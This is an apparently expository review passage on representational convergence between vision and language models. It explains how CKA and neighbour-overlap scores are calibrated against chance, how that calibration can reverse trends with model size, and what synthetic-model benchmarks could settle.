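Layer width is one factor that affects the CKA score of unrelated representations. For random Gaussian data with 1,024 inputs, CKA between a vision layer of 768 neurons and a language layer of 2,048 would be about 0.53. Widening the language layer to 8,192 neurons would raise this to 0.62. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of inputs, so it does not depend on width.

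The other reason is depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, so deeper models had more chances of a high score. If a single unrelated pair of layers scores above 0.1 in 5% of cases, the highest of 20 independent pairs does so in 64% of cases. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it still grows with depth.

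To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole analysis on mismatched data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity remains 1:

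$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

Some invented numbers show how this can affect a trend:

| Measure | Model | Original score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Small | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| CKA | Large | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Neighbour overlap | Small | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.086 |
| Neighbour overlap | Large | 0.135 | 0.015 | 0.122 |

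The larger model has a higher CKA than the smaller one before calibration but a lower one afterwards, because the CKA threshold rises faster with model size than the score does. The threshold for neighbour overlap stays the same, so its trend remains after calibration.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar contrast in 204 pairs of vision and language models. They correlated each measure with the language models' ranking by performance:

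| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA, a neighbour-restricted CKA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

They conclude that models are converging on local neighbourhoods rather than on a common overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are, since CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on short distances, showed no similarity after calibration.

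Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. They add that calibrated scores can provide evidence for convergence but cannot prove it. A correlation of 0.45 means that some of the CKA trend remains, so the results weaken the evidence for global convergence but do not show that it is absent.

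### Whether neighbour overlap is local

An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may not be very close to it. In a small collection, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. When Koepke and colleagues searched for ten neighbours in much larger collections, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection.

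Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. If they are right, the neighbour overlap that remains after calibration in Gröger and colleagues' study measures coarse structure. They also found that the trend with language-model performance levels off for recent models.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the input, so the measure tests finer distinctions. When they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between language models that differed only in their seed hardly changed.

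This result supports part of each argument. Overlap can fall in a larger collection even when models share just as much at the original scale, so the lower scores do not refute the earlier finding. But models trained from different seeds kept their agreement at the finer scale, so the fall is not inevitable. The vision–language pairs did not keep theirs, which is evidence that they share less fine structure.

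### Spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) gives a different reason to question the contrast between local and global similarity. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on their size. Either difference could explain why calibration affects the two measures differently.

To separate the two, the study introduces a global measure that ignores the size of distances. For each model, a minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links and the smallest possible total length. The measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, it generally increased with model size across the same kind of vision–language comparison. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap over 204 model pairs was 0.968.

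The study then counts a shared link less if the models disagree about its length. After scaling the distances $d_X$ and $d_Y$ to a common size, it gives the link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_X - \ln d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter (this $\tau$ is unrelated to the calibration threshold). If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$, 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.00007 for $\tau = 0.01$.

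| $\tau$ | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule must lower the scores, so the table alone is weak evidence about convergence. The stronger evidence is that the increase in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The study concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. Noise may explain some of the flattening, since only the few links with almost equal lengths contribute to the score under the strictest settings.

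Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree measure captures much global structure. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree lacked one of these links, adding it would create a loop, and removing a longer link from the loop would shorten the tree. In their experiments, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared.

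This explains why tree overlap follows neighbour overlap so closely, although such links already make up about 85% of each tree. The remaining links, which join separate groups, are better evidence of global agreement. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance. The increase in shared links with model size was not statistically established, so whether the trees show global convergence remains unresolved.

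### The same order of distances with different scores

CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even when all the distances in two models have the same order. Shi and colleagues prove this by applying an increasing function to the distances. This leaves neighbours and spanning trees unchanged, since they depend only on the order, but it can lower CKA, which depends on the values.

A simple construction shows how far. Take a representation $X$ and add one new neuron for each input, which has activation $a$ for that input and 0 for all others. Every squared distance between two inputs increases by $2a^2$. The order of all distances is unchanged, and neighbour overlap with the original is 1. As $a$ grows, however, all distances become almost equal, and standard CKA approaches

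$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_X}{n-1}} .$$

With 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 0.16. Debiased CKA stays at 1 here because the new neurons affect only the diagonal of the table. However, a curved function of the distances can lower this score too.

Two models with low CKA and high neighbour overlap could therefore still agree on the order of even the largest distances, so these scores do not show that agreement is only local. In the vision–language comparisons, however, the overlap of about 0.1 is enough to rule out a common order.

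Shi and colleagues also checked how much of the disagreement an increasing function could explain. They first fitted one model's squared distances to the other's with a constant and a scale factor. Allowing any increasing function instead explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference. Most of what remained was disagreement about which inputs are further apart. The mathematical argument shows that an increasing function can make the two measures conflict, but the data suggest that this is not the main reason these models differ.

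### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues challenge the Aristotelian conclusion more directly by questioning how the highest score is calibrated. After shuffling, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that agree best, but the threshold set from that score applies to every layer.

Suppose that each model has one layer with genuine similarity to a vision model and one that matches it only by chance:

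| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of the similar layer | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance level of the similar layer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance level of the other layer | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Similar layer calibrated alone | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Highest score calibrated over both layers | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The similar layer improves with size, yet the calibrated maximum falls because the chance level of the other layer rises faster.

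In real models, Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models:

| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families. When CKA was calibrated at a fixed depth instead, with the activations prepared as Huh and colleagues prepared them, the trend kept its sign in every family. Combining the layers before calibration can therefore make the CKA trend disappear.

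LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each LLaMA-1 layer pair separately before taking the maximum reversed the trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. The trends at a fixed depth also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues' method limits extreme activations before scaling each input's vector to length one. With scaling alone, the BLOOMZ trend at mid depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The neighbour trend remains after calibration, but not under every reasonable choice of preparation.

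Gröger and colleagues' procedure is still valid for testing whether the highest score exceeds what unrelated models would produce, but Shi and colleagues' results cast doubt on using the calibrated value to compare models of different sizes.

### What a benchmark could settle

A benchmark with artificial models could test this last use. Researchers could build one series of models that grow wider and deeper while the signal they share stays constant, and another in which the shared signal also grows. A suitable procedure would show no trend in the first series and an upward trend in the second. Gröger and colleagues' main test of the highest score across layers used unrelated models, so it checks for false alarms but not for missed trends.

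Models trained from different seeds could provide a similar check on the effect of collection size. If a measure stops detecting the agreement between these models as the collection grows, the drop in its scores for vision and language models is weak evidence of how much those models share.

Such tests could show which procedure recovers a known trend, but not how much agreement should count as convergence. Huh and colleagues' idealised claim implies that models agree on all distances, whereas the Aristotelian version requires only that they share neighbours. Two models could therefore meet one standard and fail the other, even if both scores were correct.

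A rising score would also not show that models are getting closer to the truth. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same problem. They found that more similar representations did not always come with better performance on new data, and that more training data could make the representations less similar. For a simple linear network with equal amounts of signal and noise, their formula gives a correlation between the two representations of 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.50 with twice as many.

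*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a shared reality from similarity scores. When several causes can produce the same internal state, a correlation does not determine which of them the state represents. Vision and language models might have common neighbours because both learned how people photograph and describe things. A score computed from their activations could not distinguish this from a common representation of the things themselves.
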